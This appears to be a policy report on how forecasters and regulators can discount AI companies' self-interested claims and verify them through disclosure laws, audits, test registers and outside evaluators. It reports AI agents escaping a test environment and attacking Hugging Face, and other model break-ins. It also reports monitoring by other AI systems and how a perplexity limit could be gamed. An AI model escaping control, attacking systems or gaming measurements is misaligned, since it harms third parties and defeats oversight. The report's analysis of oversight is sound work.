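Stock markets offer a large test of whether people discount advice from those who stand to gain from it. Analysts at brokerage firms tell investors to buy, hold or sell shares, and they have several reasons to be positive. "Buy" earns more commission because anyone can act on it, while "sell" mostly concerns people who already own the share. Companies tend to shut out analysts who criticise them. Analysts whose banks are paid to sell a company's shares have the most to gain from praising it.

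Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that only 4.5% of stock analysts' recommendations were negative. They studied trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, using large trades as a proxy for institutions and small trades as a proxy for individuals. Large traders in effect moved each recommendation down a step. They sold after "hold", didn't react to "buy", and bought only after "strong buy" from an analyst with no tie to the company's share sale. Small traders bought after "buy", did nothing unusual after "hold", and treated analysts with and without such ties alike, and they lost money as a result.

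Small traders may not have known which analysts had ties, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they could have discounted all analysts a little and didn't. They also paid no special attention to analysts whose firms never sold shares for companies, who were the least biased and easy to identify. Competition didn't help, since analysts with ties were more positive about shares that more analysts covered. Trade size is a crude guide to who is trading, and institutions might have ignored analysts because they had other information. But W. P. Carey School of Business' *Analyze this* (2006) describes another study, of more than 50,000 reports by 2,794 analysts, in which larger traders also made more money from the advice and smaller ones seemed less aware of analysts' conflicts of interest.

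People give too much weight to advice from poor sources and may give too little to advice from good ones. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people who made an estimate, saw someone else's, and could then change their own. They moved 32% of the way toward the estimates of advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% toward those of neutral advisers and 48% toward those of good ones, so the poor advisers had two-thirds as much influence as the good ones. Moving 48% of the way is about right when the adviser knows as much as you do, but too little when the adviser knows a good deal more.

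The timing of company news also misleads people. If managers release good news early and hold back bad news as long as they can, each piece of bad news will be larger when it comes out. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found that, as this predicts, share prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. Earlier evidence conflicts, partly because researchers can't see what managers know. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, estimated managers' hidden bad news from the bets of investors who expected the share price to fall, and found that managers with more hidden bad news disclosed less of it.

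Terry College's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* reports that John Campbell and colleagues found managers still delayed bad news after a US rule of 2000 made companies tell all investors their news at the same time. Earlier research seemed to show that the rule had ended the delays, but it missed how its measurements were affected when managers began to forecast earnings as a range, such as 2 to 6 cents a share instead of 4. Managers who fear for their jobs wait and hope that good news will turn up, but they stopped delaying if they could expect a severance payment of about $8 million, or nine times a typical chief executive's salary.

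A forecaster can therefore treat late safety results as evidence that they are bad. Suppose a company publishes good results within a month with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.4. A month without results is then three times as likely if the results are bad (0.6 versus 0.2), which raises a 30% suspicion of bad results to 56%. These numbers are also invented, but a delay should raise the suspicion unless the company has some harmless reason for it.

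### When a warning makes the advice worse

Telling people plainly that an adviser has an interest doesn't ensure that they discount the advice properly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can make their judgments worse. Some students estimated the value of coins in a jar after a short look from a distance, with advice from others who had examined the jar closely. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when it was too high, and the estimators were told this in only one of them.

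Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Advisers paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, no warning | Paid for high estimates, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Typical size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
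| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators had been warned. Cain suggests that they raised their advice because they expected estimators to discount it, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Compared with the group whose advisers had no conflict, warned estimators discounted the advice by about $4 more, but the advice was nearly $8 higher.

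The warned group's average estimate came closest to the truth only because everybody tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice happened to push estimates in the right direction. The group's individual estimates were more scattered, which made its errors larger. Its loss of pay was only borderline statistically significant. A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, avoided the undervaluation problem because advisers judged house prices fairly well. Their average advice was about $204,000 with no conflict of interest, $236,000 with a hidden one, and $255,000 with a disclosed one.

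Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, or when clients can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that in those experiments the advisers had to lie outright and the clients could often tell. In real life, a biased adviser usually believes the advice and can plausibly defend it. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the description fits AI companies quite well, because nobody can look up whether safeguards are "robust enough". Disclosure can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice, even as they trust the adviser less, as Sah (2023) describes in *The paradox of disclosure*.

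Readers already know that AI companies have an interest in how their products are judged, so the companies are in the same position as advisers whose listeners have been warned about a conflict of interest. People at a company may feel free to exaggerate a little in a launch post because readers expect it. And, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, a company that expects readers to take five points off a score has a reason to add five. When nobody can check a claim, the company can offset any discount it expects, which is another reason to put more weight on claims that outsiders can test.

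A forecaster should write down an estimate before reading the company's, then ask whether the company's evidence justifies changing it, because knowing that a number is biased may not stop it from influencing the estimate. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up made no significant difference.

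### The case for ignoring company leaders

A simpler policy would be to ignore what company leaders say about AI, as one would ignore a tobacco executive on the safety of cigarettes. These leaders have investors to please, and plenty of other forecasters don't run a company. The policy is easy to follow, companies can't game it by exaggerating, and it requires no guessing at probabilities.

Ignoring a statement with a low likelihood ratio makes a forecast only slightly less accurate. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. On this measure, using the wrong probability raises the expected error by the square of its distance from the right one. In the first example, where the right answer is 39%, someone who ignores the boast and stays at 30% adds 0.008 to their expected error. Someone who believes it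 too readily and goes to 90% adds 0.26, about 30 times as much. So a reader who has to choose between believing boasts and ignoring them should ignore them.

Ignoring an admission is a much bigger mistake than ignoring a boast. Staying at 30% when the right answer is 72% adds a penalty of 0.18, over 20 times the penalty for ignoring the boast. Ignoring a computer-checked proof would be worse still. Ignoring company statements makes most sense for forecasts, slogans and general reassurance, but it makes no sense for evidence that happens to come from a company.

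Even company leaders' forecasts deserve some weight, because the leaders have seen models that nobody outside has and their forecasts can contain new information. AI companies are more like car makers than tobacco companies here. Someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years would want to hear from the industry, while allowing for its wish to sound impressive.

A discount also moves the forecaster back toward what they believed before, which helps only if that belief was sound. In AI it often wasn't, as the superforecasters' mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad showed. Someone who heavily discounts company leaders' statements should put the same effort into checking their own earlier belief against recent progress.

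The discount should also depend on the leader's past forecasts. If someone has said "next year" every year, another "next year" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and deserves to be ignored. A forecast carries more information if the person has changed their predicted dates before, especially if they moved one later when their company would have preferred it sooner.

### Suggested discounts

The discounts below are judgements based on the record so far. Where a claim is simply true or false, the table shows how it should change the belief of a reader who started at 30%. For claims about danger, the 30% is the reader's belief that there is a serious problem.

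| Kind of claim | Suggested discount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or program that anyone can check | None | The reader only has to confirm that it shows what the company says it shows |
| Benchmark score that an outsider has repeated in the same way | None, unless the questions are old | A repeat rules out misreporting but not memorised answers |
| Unrepeated score on a question-and-answer test | 1 to 3 points | Outsiders' scores have come out close to the companies' |
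| Unrepeated score on an agent test | About 5 points, with a margin of 10 either way | The software around the model can move the score a long way |
| Score of the best of several versions | 1.2 standard deviations for five versions, 2 if the number is unknown | The winner was probably lucky |
| Lead over a rival's model | All of it below 3 points, or below 10 on agent tests, unless one tester ran both | The company chose the tests and often the conditions |
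| Customer's story or slogan about usefulness | Nearly all: 30% becomes about 34% | It shows that something worked once |
| Leader's dated forecast | Add a year or two and allow for several more; ignore dates that slip every year | Leaders have mostly been right about direction and early about timing, but sometimes progress has beaten them |
| General reassurance about safeguards or risk | About three-quarters: 30% falls only to 22% | Nearly every company would give it |
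| Clean result on a danger test, with the failing score fixed beforehand | Moderate: 30% falls to about 13% | A bad result would be hard to describe as a good one, but the test may have been weak |
| Silence about a test the company could easily have run | Not a claim, but 30% rises to about 43%, and further if rivals publish theirs | Companies with bad results have more reason to keep quiet |
| Admission of a specific failure | Small: 30% rises to about 72% | Few companies would say it if it weren't true, and the real number of failures may be higher |
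| Warning that also shows off the product | Large: 30% rises to about 39% | A company might give it to impress buyers |
| Promise to pause or slow down | Nearly all, unless breaking it would be expensive | Several companies have weakened or dropped such promises |

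## How can regulators avoid relying on the company's word?

A forecaster has to work with whatever an AI company publishes, but a regulator can demand evidence, punish false statements and send in inspectors. Some of these powers still depend heavily on the company's honesty. A safety report written by the company depends on that honesty almost entirely, while a test that an outsider designs and runs depends on it much less.

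### Making companies publish and report

American states have started by requiring written disclosure. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies liable for some catastrophes their models caused. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, observed that state bills have since focused more on transparency and less on liability. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

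SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. According to a summary in the National Law Review, they must update the framework within 30 days of any material change. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

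*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, explains California's approach. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and assigns government bodies to check it. This gives lawmakers better evidence for later rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, argues for a similar approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

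The law's weakness is that each company writes the plan it has to follow. This gives companies a reason to write vague plans, because it is harder to show that a company broke one. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, described the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then be honest about it. In February 2026 his group accused OpenAI of breaking even that rule by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without extra safeguards that its own framework called for (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, but some safety researchers disagreed.

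The duty to report incidents under SB 53, California's AI safety law, failed its first big test. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for about two and a half days. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This rule gives regulators no information about near misses, which probably happen more often and reveal many of the same weaknesses.

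The 10^26 threshold may also leave out important models. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 fell below it. The regulator has to get compute figures from the company, because outsiders can only estimate them. A California bill, the Assure Act, would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, and would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

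New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New Yorkers won't be able to read the incident reports, because the act exempts the reports from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Other states may not see them either, although Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Illinois also has a law that takes effect in 2027.

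The European Union asks for more in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but signing is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before release and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, a rule that would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the model were on the European market. Most of this information goes to officials, not the public.

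The EU can also impose much larger fines than California. Its maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.4 billion for a company with $47 billion in revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the same company takes in about every 11 minutes.

### Punishing false statements

Required reports are useful only if companies are penalized for lying in them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it can do little about companies that are sincerely too optimistic.

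Older laws cover a wider range of claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of a shopping app called Nate with fraud, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by describing purchases as automated when overseas workers were completing them by hand. These firms were accused of claiming AI they didn't have, which is much easier to prove than a claim that slightly exaggerates how well a real model works.

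Most of what large AI companies say would be hard to challenge this way. US courts tend to treat vague praise, such as "a new standard for professional work", as ordinary salesmanship. A 1995 law also protects listed companies' forecasts if they label them as forecasts and add meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover a company's first public share sale, so Anthropic couldn't use it for its prospectus, but it can use it for forecasts it makes now that its shares trade publicly.

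Consumer-protection law works better against exaggerated test results, because an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance, and ordered the company to stop making such claims without good evidence. The same rule could apply to an AI company's claim about how rarely its model makes things up. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It has to obtain an order first, and can then fine the company for breaking it.

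In 2026 the FTC used its power over unfair and deceptive practices to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Subpoenas let investigators get documents that no company would publish. But a subpoena isn't an accusation, and the public may never learn what the documents contain.

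California went further on November 16, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

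No court has tested these allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, an investigator can obtain information that voluntary disclosure did not provide. An investigator's power also has limits. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If those systems miss something, the company has no record of it to give an investigator.

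Private groups can sue too. In November four nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asking a court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to change their conduct. Lawsuits like this could eventually reveal internal documents, as the tobacco cases did.

### Protecting staff who report problems

Employees can tell regulators what a company decided not to publish. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers, and lets employees who win a retaliation case recover their legal fees. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

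Late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protection in California's AI law, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a danger test was badly run would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, notes that AI may create new risks that no law yet forbids, and recommends both extra protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

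Whistleblower rewards favour reports about harm to shareholders over reports about harm to the public. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. An employee who can show that a company lied to investors about its models' abilities could therefore become rich, while one who can show that it ran a careless test for bioweapons risk might get no reward beyond keeping their job.

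Employees can also be mistaken or exaggerate, so a regulator should treat an employee's report as a reason to request specific records that could confirm or refute it.

### Registering tests before the results are known

Drug companies have to register many trials before they start, and a register of AI tests could work similarly. Before running a danger test, a company would file the model version, the test, the software and number of attempts, and the score that would count as dangerous. It would file the result afterwards, good or bad. A missing result would then be visible, and the company couldn't raise the threshold for danger after seeing how the model did.

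Fixing the test conditions matters because companies change them. Anthropic ran one model on 489 of the 500 tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and its next model on all 500, while OpenAI used a subset of 477. The companies may have had good reasons for these choices, but a reader who sees only the percentages can't tell that they came from different sets of tasks.

No law yet requires such a register. SB 53 provides a small part of one by requiring large developers to publish their thresholds for dangerous abilities. But a company can change a threshold and publish the change up to 30 days later, so the public might learn of the new threshold after the model is on sale. Reuel and colleagues say a good evaluation report should cover advance registration, but they leave it to separate registration systems because their own tool can only collect information that companies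 have published. Reporting is poor even on simpler matters. For the typical benchmark in their collection, the published documentation covered 10.7% of the items they looked for.

A company could easily cheat a register of tests by running a test privately, seeing a good result, and then registering the test and running it again. Registering every experiment would be impractical, so the regulator could limit the register to the tests a company relies on for release decisions, and require the company to keep automatic logs of all the others. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the logs. If a company left out 40 bad runs and inspectors examined 5% of all runs, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If it left out only ten, the chance would be 40%. Somebody other than the company would have to store a copy of the logs, so that the company couldn't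 delete any before the inspectors arrived.

### Letting outsiders test

Outside testers don't need to believe a company's report if they can run the tests themselves. But they need the company's permission to test anything it hasn't released. Anthropic announced formal terms for such testing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

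| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company still controls | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

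METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, because its staff can look around like employees and may find problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations with different skills, including Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model. But it also gives OpenAI more room to remove material, since almost anything inside a company can be called confidential. Assessors can refuse a request for a delay, but may find that hard if they hope to be invited back. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so its terms for METR are not its general policy.

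Even narrow redactions can remove a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research. It would help if evaluators always stated whether a reader who saw all the evidence would be more worried than one who saw only the published part.

Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority and the bank can't end their work, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Long contact can also make any inspector sympathetic to the company, which is one reason American bank regulators rotate their lead examiners.

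*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more formal system. Independent auditors would have secure access to a company's staff and non-public information, including its models' internals, training records and use of computing power, and would examine models used only inside the company. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice elsewhere.

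Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more, depend less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. Only at the fourth could they rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for leading developers in general and the second, soon, for the most advanced. They think the third and fourth aren't yet feasible, so for now even a good audit can't rule out that a determined company has fooled its auditors.

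Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as expired when those conditions change. This would partly address the problem of companies building models faster than they write about them.

Auditors usually have a conflict of interest because the company they audit chooses and pays them. If half of all qualified auditors would approve a borderline safety case, a company that can quietly consult three of them has a seven in eight chance of finding at least one who approves. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for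 financial auditors in 2002. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from such a system. Their interest is a reason to examine the details carefully, but it doesn't weaken the case for outside checks.

Government testing doesn't depend on the company's money, but so far the US public has learned very little from it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. In practice, the government has used other powers. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing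 System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing.

Officials may learn a lot from early access, and outsiders can see when they delay or withdraw a model. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so the public can't tell how strict the tests are or what it means when officials don't intervene in a release. People who didn't trust the company's word now have to trust the government's as well, and this government wants American companies to lead. A government tester can publish useful results, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for Claude Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic's announcement.

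### Seven ways to loosen control over information

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that could stop companies from managing evidence about risk. The examples and drawbacks in the table are this report's own illustrations.

| Policy option | What it might mean for AI | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Improve scientific oversight | A public body reviews the methods of danger tests | Few experts have no ties to the companies |
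| Change liability and immunity rules | Lower penalties for incidents that a company reports itself | Careless companies may escape punishment |
| Externalise risk assessments | Outsiders choose and run the tests | The company still controls access |
| Limit confidentiality protections | Companies can't treat safety results as trade secrets | Some details would help attackers |
| Protect people who report risks | Protection covers all staff and contractors | Regulators need time to sort good reports from bad |
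| Expand legal privileges | People suing a company can't use its internal safety reviews | Victims lose evidence |
| Mandate experimentation | Companies must follow users for months to look for slow harms | The regulator has to know which tests to demand |

Two of the options conflict, since limiting confidentiality opens a company's files and expanding legal privileges closes some of them. Both can make sense if the privilege applies only in lawsuits and the regulator can still read everything. But tobacco companies had their lawyers control research partly to keep it out of court, so a broad privilege for "safety reviews" would encourage companies to label anything awkward a safety review.

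The last option addresses tests that the company never ran. Publication, whistleblowers and audits do little about these, because they mostly reveal what the company already knows.

### How the rules can backfire

SB 53 requires companies to report critical incidents they discover, so a company that doesn't look for them has less to report. Anthropic searched its own records and found four break-ins by its models. A less careful company with the same number of break-ins could truthfully say it knew of none, and look safer.

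A regulator could correct reported incident counts by measuring what share of incidents each company detects. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents, and one finds nine while the other finds two. The regulator secretly plants 20 fake incidents in each company's records. The first company's monitoring catches 18, or 90%, and the second's catches four, or 20%. Dividing each company's reported incidents by its detection rate gives an estimate of ten for both, so the more careful company no longer looks worse. Real estimates would be rougher, and the fakes would have to closely resemble real incidents.

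Liability can also make companies say less. In his complaint against OpenAI, Bonta supports his claim that the company knew the danger by noting that it has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That is a fair argument, but lawyers at other AI companies could conclude that publishing fewer warnings is safer. Liability for what a company knows can also discourage testing, and so can a duty to publish every result, as the model of hidden test results showed.

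Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report their own unintended mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI law could similarly set a low penalty for incidents a company reports promptly and a high one for those it hides. The gap between the two penalties matters more than the size of either, because a company that expects the same fine either way has no reason to report.

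### Objections from industry and from its critics

Companies and their allies object that disclosure is dangerous and expensive. In *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses in a system. SB 53 addresses much of this by letting companies redact such material if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. But readers then have to trust the company's redactions unless a regulator reads the originals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that reporting rules can be too broad for anyone to act on or too narrow for real oversight. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the second problem.

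Others object to states making the rules. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that state AI laws may violate the US Constitution by imposing costs far beyond the state's borders. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said of state experiments that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". This is a reasonable objection to rules on model design, because a company can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas, but it is a weaker objection to rules that require companies to publish reports, since one report can serve every state.

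A single national law would avoid the problem, but the federal government has not passed one and has opposed state regulation. A consensus is nevertheless emerging around published safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 24 state attorneys general has opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws.

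Critics on the other side fear that the companies will write the rules. Winshell's earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), describes how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Brookings, another research institute, observes that much of the final law codifies what large companies already claim to do. A California Assembly analysis of the bill listed two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents, and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended. That looks like ordinary lobbying to weaken a law rather than a plan to shut out smaller rivals through regulation, since they would bear few of its duties anyway.

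Capture can also happen through jobs. Three people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives incident reports, as the Carnegie report discloses. This doesn't mean any of them did anything wrong, and few people understand both AI and regulation. But officials who may later want a job at an AI company have a reason not to be too hard on it, so they need waiting periods as well as auditors.

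### When companies propose the yardstick

A company can also influence regulation by suggesting what to measure. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

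To calculate it, testers show the model a text and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) Suppose the probabilities for four words were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. Multiplied together they make 1/4,096, and the fourth root of that is 1/8. The perplexity is 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

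perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better, and better prediction has generally gone with greater ability. Perplexity is easy to measure, gives a single number, and can reveal something the company might not have advertised. After OpenAI published its own perplexity record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), METR used the data to calculate that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

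However, OpenAI had measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. It presumably knew its own results when it proposed the measure, while nobody outside knew how its competitors would score. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and getting rewards. That training can make a model far more useful, and more dangerous, without making it better at predicting text.

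A company could easily game the measure. Suppose its model gives the right next word a probability of 1/4 every time, for a perplexity of 4. The company then mixes each prediction half and half with a random guess from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The right word now gets a probability of about 1/8, and perplexity doubles to about 8. The model would appear to comply comfortably with a rule that perplexity must stay above 6, but anyone who removed the random guesses would have the original model back.

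Anthropic has interests here too, and a company is likely to notice faults in a measure its competitor proposes. But regulators can check Kaplan's objections without trusting him. A regulator that wanted to use perplexity could choose a text no company had seen, run the test on the model itself, and add tests of what the finished model can do on long tasks. It would need its own skilled staff to do this, and New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).
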